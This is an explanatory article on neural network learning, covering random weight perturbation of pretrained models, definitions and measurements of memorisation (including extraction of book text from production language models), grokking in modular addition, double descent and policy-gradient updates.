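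(number of weights) − (dimension of the set of correct settings) + 1

For a network with 10,000 weights and a 9,900-dimensional set of correct settings, 101 examples are enough to learn the true rule without error. This requires that the labels contain no noise and that the network is built from smooth functions, can represent the true rule exactly, and fits the examples exactly. If the fit is only approximate, the theorem guarantees a small error instead of none.

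These theorems describe what a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data would be like, but none of them provides a practical training method for finding one.

### Random changes to a trained language model

Blind guessing becomes practical when it starts from a model that has already learned a lot. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained language model and added different random noise to the weights of each. They scored every copy on a small set of practice questions, kept the best 50, and answered new questions by taking a vote among them. Unlike evolution strategies, the method has only one round and never updates the original model.

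Gan and Isola compared this with standard post-training, the further training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights on mathematics, programming, story-writing and chemistry. With the same amount of training computation, the random method mostly matched or beat the alternatives, including GRPO and evolution strategies. In one run, a cluster of 200 processors tested 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-weight model in 3.2 minutes, and the best 50 reached 70% on the arithmetic task Countdown.

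Part of the advantage came from voting. Some comparisons set the combined vote of 50 altered copies against a single answer from a model trained in the standard way. When Gan and Isola applied voting to the standard models too, those models' scores also rose, to about 79% on Countdown. A single altered copy did much worse than the group of 50.

Gan and Isola propose that a large pretrained model sits in a "thicket" of specialists, where many small changes to the weights make it better at one task and worse at others. In larger models, a larger share of random changes helped. The method did not improve GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, and it began to work well at about 1.5 billion. When it started from untrained weights, it scored close to zero at every size. In terms of guess and check, p is tiny for an untrained network, but pretraining moves the weights to a region where p is large enough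 for a few thousand draws to succeed.

Some of the improvement was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 percentage points from questions it had already solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had previously got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation. They left the model's weights unchanged and only added a random number to its score for each possible next piece of text. They kept these numbers the same throughout every answer, so each set of numbers made the model prefer some words over others. They then chose the 50 sets that worked best on practice questions and took a vote among the resulting answers, as Gan and Isola had done.

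On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights from 63.3% to 81.3%. Changing the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of random variants and 80.7% with five times as many. With 5,000 variants each, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six.

Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to variety, selection and voting. For a strong model, variety and voting produce most of the improvement. When the 7-billion-weight model answered each MATH-500 problem 50 times with ordinary random sampling and took the most common answer, it scored 77.7% without selection. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were often too unreliable for a vote to help.

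Changes to the weights seem to work much the same way. In a test on Countdown, a simple estimate of how the noise would shift the output scores correctly predicted about 90% of the cases in which the noise changed the model's next choice. The rebuttal means that nearby specialists aren't needed to explain the gains, but they may still exist. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and note that larger ones could behave differently.

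## Memorisation and the evidence for it

Networks can fit training labels that follow no rule, but they have to memorise them. Researchers measure memorisation in three ways, which can give different results.

### Three definitions

**Leave-one-out.** Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares networks trained with and without a particular example:

memorisation of example i = Pr[correct on i after training on all examples] − Pr[correct on i after training on all examples except i]

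"Correct" means matching the label in the training data, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities account for random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If 95% of networks trained with a photograph label it correctly and 20% of those trained without it do, the photograph's score is 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if its score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The average score over examples and datasets equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. A method that gets 100% of training examples and 80% of new ones right therefore has an average score of about 0.2.

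Studies of language models often look for text copied verbatim from the training data and measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common test gives the model 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

**Stored information.** Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a text that the model expects takes fewer bits. To leave out general knowledge, they compare the trained model with a reference model that approximates the overall pattern of the data:

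bits memorised = log₂ p(trained model) − log₂ p(reference model)

If the result is negative, it counts as zero. Each doubling of the text's probability adds one bit.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text containing a request for 2^100 and the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. The answer has 31 digits, so a model that assigns equal probability to every digit needs about 103 bits to encode it. The three definitions can give different results for this text, depending on what the models can do and how often the text appears.

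| Situation | Memorised by leave-one-out? | Reproduced? | Bits memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models can do the arithmetic | No | Yes | About 0 |
| Neither can, and the trained model learned the answer from two copies of the text | No | Yes | About 103 |
| Neither can, and one copy raised the probability of each correct digit from 0.1 to 0.2 | No | No | 31 |
| Neither can, and the trained model learned the answer from one copy | Yes | Yes | About 103 |

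A model that can do the arithmetic can produce the answer without having seen the text. If the training data contains two copies of the text, leaving one out changes nothing, because the model can still learn the answer from the other. If training only doubles the probability of each digit in a 31-digit answer, the model has stored 31 bits but would produce the whole answer about twice in 10^22 attempts.

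### Fitting random labels

The best-known evidence that networks can memorise comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with random ones. A network with 1.65 million weights fitted every random label but classified only 9.78% of new pictures correctly, about the same as guessing among ten categories. With the true labels and the same settings, the network again fitted every training picture and classified 85.75% of new ones correctly.

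Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. Networks also fitted pictures made of pure noise, and one fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, but their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

One explanation for generalisation was that a network's design, or a penalty on large weights, in effect restricts it to simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that such a restriction would have stopped the network from fitting the random labels. The penalty also wasn't essential, since adding it raised accuracy on new pictures only from 85.75% to 86.03%. The random-label result doesn't rule out a soft bias towards simple rules.

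As with the forms decided by coin toss, getting one random label wrong doesn't help a learner avoid errors on the rest.

### How memorising networks treat new pictures

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) compared networks that had fitted the same data from different starting weights. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and another 20 on a single set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed about new pictures. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on new pictures their answers became more confident and more different from one another as training went on.

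Attri and Guth found that a network's answer to a given new picture was equally likely to be any of the ten categories, depending on its starting weights. The networks would have agreed if each had given the new picture the label of the most similar training picture and all had measured similarity in the same way.

They also counted how often each picture had to appear in training before a network fitted 95% of its training set. If the network stored each random label separately, adding unrelated examples should not reduce this number. But it fell as the dataset grew, roughly following the formula

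presentations per example = a + b/n

where n is the number of training pictures. With a fixed batch size, a was about 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random labels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for both. Taking b as 75,000 gives these values:

| Training pictures | Presentations with true labels | Presentations with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 41 |
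| 50,000 | 12 | 36 |

Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once and don't treat the formula as a law for larger datasets. The limits of about 10 and 35 therefore apply only to this experiment.

Part of the fall in presentations may come from extra updates. With a fixed batch size, one pass through 50,000 pictures takes 463 weight updates, compared with 29 for 3,125 pictures. But the number of presentations also fell when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, keeping updates per pass roughly constant. They haven't identified the cause. Training on one random label seems to make others faster to learn, even though it gives no information about them.

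Memorised examples may also depend on different directions in weight space from general rules. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 noise pictures with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a network to fit all the data. They then measured how much changing the weights in each direction affected the network's output, averaged over the training data. A direction that matters for only one picture has a smaller average effect than one that matters for many.

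Bernstein and colleagues kept only the 45 or so most influential directions in the first layer. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed near its maximum, but the network gave the memorised label to fewer than 30% of the noise pictures. They did not find this difference between ordinary and noise pictures when they tested the last layer. In another test, they gave 10% of the ordinary pictures wrong labels. Removing the less influential directions from some layers made the network give these pictures their true labels at a rate well above chance.

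### How much a language model can store

Random text has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Morris and colleagues used random text to measure capacity. They trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits.

As the number of sequences grew, the amount each model stored rose, then levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

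Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per weight with random labels. Such measurements are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of weights added to existing models. Some of its readings on the largest datasets were zero because training ended before any sequence was learned well enough to count.

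Even by the highest of these estimates, a large language model has nowhere near enough capacity to store most of its training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Most of its ability to predict text must therefore come from patterns that many texts share.

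### Reproducing training text

A model may produce a passage from its training data only because the passage is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared training text with similar text the model had never seen. They tested OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion weights, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles. It reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the training passages, but the estimated rate for unseen passages was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was not evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a long match much stronger evidence.

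Researchers disagree about how strongly a model's reproduction of training text shows that it memorised that text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough deduplicated text, the models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones. They conclude that these matches came from generalisation. Cooper and colleagues accept that a match alone does not prove memorisation, but they object to treating reproduction as unreliable evidence in general. A model may have seen near-copies of supposedly unseen text, and a comparison with similar unseen text can show whether the model memorised a passage or the passage was just predictable.

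They also tested Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, on *The Da Vinci Code*. As a baseline, they used a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than any of the author's own prose in the later book, which is evidence that the model had memorised them. But passages covering only 12.3% of the book were likely to appear word for word in the model's output within 100,000 attempts. They found almost no evidence that the model had memorised another book, *Killer Instinct*.

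Models sold to the public can also reproduce long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by researchers at Stanford and Yale on four models available in 2025. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced almost word for word.

| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
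| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover the text of eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. They also used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise only 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences. According to *Position*, a passage usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model memorises it word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that models reproduced much less training text when prompted with ordinary sentences than when prompted with excerpts from that text. Without a prompt, they often reproduced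 at least as much as they did with the excerpts, but most of it was duplicated material such as software licences.

### Why memorising rare cases can help

Feldman argues that memorisation is sometimes necessary for good performance on new cases. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles, so a training set may have only one example of some combinations.

Suppose a learner can't work out a photograph's label from the other photographs. Memorising the label helps if similar photographs appear later, because the same label is likely to be right for them. If none ever appear, memorising it gains almost nothing but does little harm. The learner can't tell from one example which case it faces, so it does best to memorise the label either way.

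In a simplified model of this situation, Feldman proves that on average

error on new cases ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

where a one-off example is the only one of its kind in the training data, and τ is the expected true frequency of such a kind. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, a learner that fails to fit them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, which is wrong about 15% of the time.

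The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If the only example of a rare kind has a wrong label, the learner may have no reason to prefer a different answer. But if it has seen many correctly labelled examples of a kind, memorising a wrong label for another example of that kind can do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorisation may make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how well the theory describes typical datasets.

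Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real pictures. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the pictures, and compared the networks trained on a given picture with those trained without it. This avoided the millions of training runs needed to leave out one picture at a time.

About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. Many of the highest-scoring pictures were unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which fits Feldman's claim that useful rare cases are hard to tell from useless ones.

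Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised training pictures that strongly affected the network's answer for a particular test picture. On ImageNet, they found 1,462 test pictures that depended on at least one such training picture, and 1,298 of them depended on only one.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, removing the influential training pictures lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from 888 test pictures, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Memorising the influential training pictures therefore helped almost exclusively with a small number of similar test pictures.

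Some of this benefit came from flaws in the datasets. The most influential training pictures were nearly always close copies of the test picture or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs of training and test pictures had weaker effects, and most of those showed similar subjects in separate photographs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument and suggests that memorising rare cases can also help networks handle new combinations of features.

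### Learning a rule and its exceptions

A network may need to learn a rule and memorise its exceptions. In English, for example, "jump" becomes "jumped", but "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem.

In Farné and colleagues' model, each input is a list of d random numbers with a yes-or-no label. A fixed linear rule decides most of the labels, as in a perceptron. A coin toss decides the remaining fraction, ε, which they call facts. The learner isn't told which labels are facts. It must apply the rule to new inputs and also give the right label when an input whose label is a fact appears again.

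A one-layer network can't both apply the rule and memorise the facts well. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets half the facts wrong, because their labels are unrelated to the rule. Changing the weights to fit the facts makes it worse at applying the rule.

Networks with more capacity can avoid much of this conflict. Farné and colleagues analyse very wide networks in which training changes only the last layer. The effect of correcting one input on another again depends on their overlap, written ρ here, and a simple formula is enough to describe it:

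K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

The first term lets the network learn the rule, and the second represents its spare capacity for storing facts. With 10,000 numbers per input, two random inputs typically have an overlap ρ of about 0.01. If μ₁ and μ⋆ are both 1, the first term passes on about 1% of a correction from one such input to the other, while the second passes on only 0.01%. Both terms have their full effect on the corrected input itself, where ρ is 1.

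The network can therefore use the second term to change its answer on one fact while hardly affecting its other answers. The effects of the first term are also small, but corrections from thousands of examples that follow the same rule add up.

The result depends on the balance between the two terms. For one standard loss, Farné and colleagues found a balance that gives perfect recall of the facts and the lowest error this type of learner can reach on new inputs. In one case, 10% of the labels were facts and there were about 2.2 training examples for every number in an input. The error on new inputs was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner.

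With 100 times as many examples, this type of learner's error eventually falls by a factor of about 10, while the best possible learner's falls by a factor of about 100. It is an open question whether any network can improve at the faster rate and still remember the facts.

Farné and colleagues also trained networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 pictures of cats, dogs and cars. The cats and dogs had their true labels, but 1,228 cars were labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. After training, the researchers refitted the last layer with different penalties on large weights. With the penalty that worked best on new pictures of cats and dogs, a two-layer network no longer reproduced some of the car labels. A four-layer network still reproduced every car label at its own best penalty.

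They do not claim that the extra layers alone explain the difference. The task may also have been easier than learning irregular verbs, because all the exceptions were cars, while irregular verbs often look much like regular ones.

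## Generalisation and the evidence for it

It is hard to prove that a network trained on photographs has learned a rule, because a new picture may closely resemble a training picture. Arithmetic allows a stricter test. Researchers can choose a problem small enough to check every case, train a network on some cases and test it on all the others.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. The count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add.

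In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on a random 30% of these sums, or about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,939. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. If it had only stored the training sums, it would have had to guess the rest and got about one in 113 right.

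Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known example, a transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible cases. It fitted the training examples in fewer than 1,000 updates, but generalised very little before 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy on unseen cases only after nearly a million.

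The delay is longer when there is less training data. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, the network had to combine two rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held 25–30% of all cases, each percentage point removed made the median wait 40–50% longer. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. Nanda and colleagues found no delay when there was enough data.

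Networks failed to learn some rules in the time allowed. Power and colleagues trained networks on up to 95% of the cases of x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the networks only memorised those cases. The formula is short, so a rule can be simple to describe and still be hard for a network to find.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. The network represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding their angles. With a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn. If k were 1, each number would have the same position as on the 113-hour clock. The network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding 1 moves the hand by 14/113 of a turn.

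To add a and b, the network does the following at each frequency:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of wa and wb, which give the position of each number on a circle.
2. It combines them to get the position of the sum, using two standard identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is at the same position as the sum.

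It then adds the results from the five frequencies to score each answer. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1 at every frequency.

One frequency would hardly be enough, because the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores widens the gap. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6. For 100 + 50, where the right answer is 37, the highest-scoring wrong answers would be 21 and 53.

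To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing nearly everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had slightly worsened the network's performance.

The network therefore computes thousands of sums on which it was never corrected. Correcting an error on 100 + 50 changes the angles for 100 and 50, which the network also uses in hundreds of other sums. For this task, the claim that each error rules out only itself is false. The test was also much stricter than most tests of generalisation, because the researchers could check every possible input.

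The method also appears in another network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same kind of trigonometric features in a model that adds numbers shown as pictures and answers with a picture.

### What happens during the delay

The sudden rise in accuracy hides a gradual change in the weights. Nanda and colleagues followed it by repeatedly measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. They found three phases:

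- **Up to about 1,400 passes.** The network memorises the training sums and makes no use of the five frequencies.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400.** The trigonometric method gradually takes over on the training sums. Loss on the unseen sums hardly changes.
- **From 9,400 to 14,000.** The network loses its memorised answers, and accuracy on the unseen sums jumps.

Their explanation relies on weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The trigonometric method can produce the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly divides the network into one set of mechanisms that generalises and another that memorises.

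Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation, a technique that discourages overfitting. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that took nearly a million updates, so weight decay is not always necessary. In their other experiments, adding it more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives.

### When memorising and generalising compete

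A network can have more than enough capacity to memorise its training data and still not grok. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that some such networks, trained on modular division, generalised with no delay. It attributes the delay in other networks to memorising being faster than learning the rule. The researchers measured how long each network took to learn the rule, and how long a network of the same size took to fit an equal amount of random labels. Small networks learned the rule faster than they memorised, and the delay appeared at roughly the size where this reversed.

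The time needed to memorise depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

passes needed ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

A dataset that fills half of a network's capacity takes about 3,100 passes to memorise, while one that fills a tenth takes about 37. Larger moduli have more cases to memorise but still follow a single rule. The researchers predicted from their measurements that no network size would consistently produce the delay above a modulus of about 168. They then tested moduli of 197 and 199 and found no size at which all ten runs had a delay.

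*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes changes to a network's design that leave it less freedom to memorise and are meant to skip the long memorisation phase.

Networks can also generalise and memorise at the same time. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, trained transformers to fill in a 6-by-6 table, computed by a fixed rule, that scores how well two five-letter strings match. They followed each table with four random bits, which the networks could only memorise. With large training sets, the networks learned to produce the whole table before they learned the four bits. Early in training, accuracy on the training tables was roughly the sum of accuracy on unseen tables and accuracy on the random bits. This suggests that the networks fit the training data partly by using what they had learned of the rule and partly by memorising.

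More data did not always speed up generalisation in So and colleagues' networks, which needed the fewest updates with a training set of intermediate size. One reason may be that small samples contain accidental patterns that help a network start learning. To test this, the researchers used a rule that turns a row of black and white cells into a new row, in which a cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black before. Knowing only one neighbour does not help predict the new cell when all rows are equally likely, but in a small sample it can help slightly by chance. When the researchers deliberately trained on rows with too many cells of one colour, networks given large training sets learned the rule in fewer updates, even though the test used ordinary rows. They have not shown that the same explanation applies to the score tables.

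A network can learn a rule and fail to use it in its answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half of the sums modulo 113, with random wrong answers for up to 80% of them. At 80%, fitting the wrong answers spoiled the networks' output on new sums. Liu and Lu then removed all but the strongest frequency from each unit's weights. The reduced network got nearly all unseen sums right, although only about 1,300 of the 12,769 possible sums had appeared in training with a correct answer.

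Liu and Lu knew which kind of structure to look for because earlier researchers had already worked out the trigonometric method. They also tried a general way of separating the units that generalise from those that memorise, but it recovered much less of the rule. Researchers could therefore miss a rule that a network has learned if nobody understands the network's method.

### Patterns first or noise first

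If networks learned general patterns before they memorised exceptions, stopping training early would keep the patterns and avoid most of the memorisation. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found evidence for this order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as the networks fitted the random ones.

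They also trained 100 networks for a single pass through the same data, each from different starting weights. With real data, the networks tended to get the same examples right and the same ones wrong, as expected if they were all learning the same simple patterns. When noise replaced the pictures, all the examples were about equally hard. In another test, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, limited the memorisation of random labels while hardly affecting accuracy on real data.

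Liu and Lu observed the opposite order in their arithmetic experiments, where networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. A three-layer network did the same on MNIST. They attribute this to full-batch training, in which each update uses all the training examples. A wrongly labelled example can then influence the update more than a correctly labelled one.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Arpit and colleagues showed that accuracy on new pictures peaks early, which can happen even if the network has already fitted some wrong labels. Liu and Lu found little difference in how quickly the network fitted two groups of training examples. "Patterns first" therefore describes many image experiments reasonably well, but it is not a general rule of training.

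### Why more weights can help

As a neural network grows, its test error often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent. Statisticians had long expected that making a model too large would harm its performance on new cases, because a larger network can represent more rules, including more bad ones.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found double descent in several kinds of network trained on images and on translation. Test error peaked at about the size where a network could only just fit its training data, and wrong labels made the peak higher. They suggest that a network of this size has in effect only one way to fit the data, so fitting a few wrong labels distorts its whole rule. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and SGD can find one that fits the wrong labels without much damage elsewhere.

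A linear model with one wrong label shows how this works. Suppose the right output is always 0, but the only training example has the label 1. If the model has a single feature, and its value on that example is 0.1, the weight must be 10 to fit the label. On a new input where the feature is 1, the model then outputs 10.

Now consider a larger model with 100 more features, each either 1 or −1. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the example, as it does for other linear models. Each new feature gets a weight of about 0.01 in size. On a new input with unrelated features, the effects of these weights mostly cancel, and the output is typically off by about 0.1. The larger model fits the wrong label as exactly as the smaller one but makes a far smaller error on new inputs.

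Wilson notes that physicists and statisticians described double descent in simple models as early as 1989, so it isn't specific to modern networks. In the cases Wilson reviews, larger trained networks also take up less memory than smaller ones once both are compressed. Adding weights can therefore strengthen a network's preference for simple rules, though it is still unclear why.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, traced much of the peak to relying on a single network. They trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 pictures with entirely random labels. The best possible prediction for such labels gives each of the ten categories a probability of 10%, which results in a loss of 2.303. Near the peak, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they gave high probabilities to wrong categories. They then trained eight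 networks with added random noise and averaged their probabilities. The averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303 and showed no pronounced peak at any width. Their analysis separates possible causes but does not fully explain the peak in deep networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same rise and fall during training, so training for longer can undo earlier overfitting. They also found that translation networks of certain sizes did worse with 4.5 times as much data, because the extra examples left them only just able to fit everything. Developers may rarely encounter these effects. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is not expected when training stops early, which may be why studies of increasingly large language models generally don't show it.

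### Models that generate pictures

A picture generator has no single right answer, so researchers need another way to tell whether it has generalised. One method is to train two models on separate collections of photographs and compare what they produce. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) describes such an experiment by Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, using diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Two models trained on small collections of faces and started from the same noise each reproduced a picture from their own training data. When the collections were large, the two models produced almost identical new faces, although they had no training pictures in common.

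The two models could not have got the same new face by copying, so their agreement is good evidence against memorisation. It is weaker evidence that they have learned the data correctly. Maillard and Goldt worked out the mathematics for a simple linear generator whose data vary a little in every direction and more strongly in one main direction. Two such models come to agree gradually as the number of examples approaches and then exceeds the number of dimensions, d. But they learn nothing about the main direction until the number of examples passes

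d / β²

where β is the strength of the extra variation. If β is 0.5, this takes four examples per dimension. By then, the overlap between the two models' outputs is already above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models can therefore miss the most important feature of the data while agreeing almost perfectly. Maillard and Goldt found the same distinction in experiments with diffusion models trained on real images.

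### Recall and computation in language models

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that disputes about whether networks memorise or generalise often stand in for disputes about whether they understand anything. The narrower question of whether a language model computed or recalled an answer is easier to test. Researchers still test it indirectly, because nobody can list all the questions a language model might face and its weights are much harder to interpret than those of a network that adds modulo 113.

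One way to test for generalisation is to alter a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. In base ten, 35 + 48 is 83. In base nine, where each column carries at 9 instead of 10, the answer is 84. A model that has learned the general method of addition should get both right. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 added almost perfectly in base ten but did much worse in base nine. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues found that models' scores on school mathematics problems fell when the numbers were changed. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores by up to 65%.

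These results showed that the models of the time depended partly on familiar wording and conditions. The models still solved many of the altered problems, however, so the results did not show that they only recalled answers. An altered problem may also be harder in itself, as base nine is for most people. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are not evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

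Another test is to trace a model's answer back to its training data. Removing each document and retraining a large model would take far too much computation, so researchers use calculus to estimate how much each document affected the answer. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this for two language models in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and answers to different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. They more often showed how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or computer code, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many such problems.

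This is the pattern one would expect if the models had learned a procedure from worked examples and applied it to new numbers. The evidence is indirect, because the influence scores are estimates and the researchers searched only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed a document containing the answer.

A third test uses problems with no known answer. If a model solves one correctly, it cannot have copied the solution, unless someone had already published it in a forgotten paper. The model may have seen much related mathematics in training, and its solution may combine known techniques in a new way. That would still be generalisation, because no training example contained the combination or the answer. One such solution would refute the claim that language models can only repeat answers they have seen.

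A solved problem is weak evidence that a model is reliable. People hear about a proof because it passed a check, and a model could produce many wrong proofs for each one that passes. The same model might also recall the answer to one question and compute the answer to another. To measure how often a model is right, researchers need to choose the problems before they know which ones it can solve, and count every failure.

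## Learning from attempts and rewards

When nobody knows the answer to a problem, there is no label to train on, but a program may still be able to check an attempt. A network can then learn by trial and error in the everyday sense. It gives an answer, receives a reward, and sees the right answer only if it produces it. The claim that a learner must give a wrong answer to find out that it is wrong is most plausible for this kind of training.

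### The policy-gradient update

A network's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses among possible actions or answers. Policy-gradient methods change the weights after each attempt so that well-rewarded choices become more likely. If the network chose answer y and received reward r, the weights change by

(learning rate) × (r − b) × (gradient of ln p(y))

Here p(y) is the network's probability for y, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. An attempt becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. With softmax and a learning rate of 1, the chosen answer's score changes by (r − b) × (1 − p(y)), and every other answer's score changes by −(r − b) times that answer's probability.

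Suppose a network is equally likely to choose any of four answers, A to D, and only A is right. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for the others, and the baseline is 0.25, the average reward for guessing. If the network tries B, B's score falls by 0.19 and the other three scores each rise by 0.06, so the update raises the scores of the untried wrong answers, C and D, as much as that of the right one.

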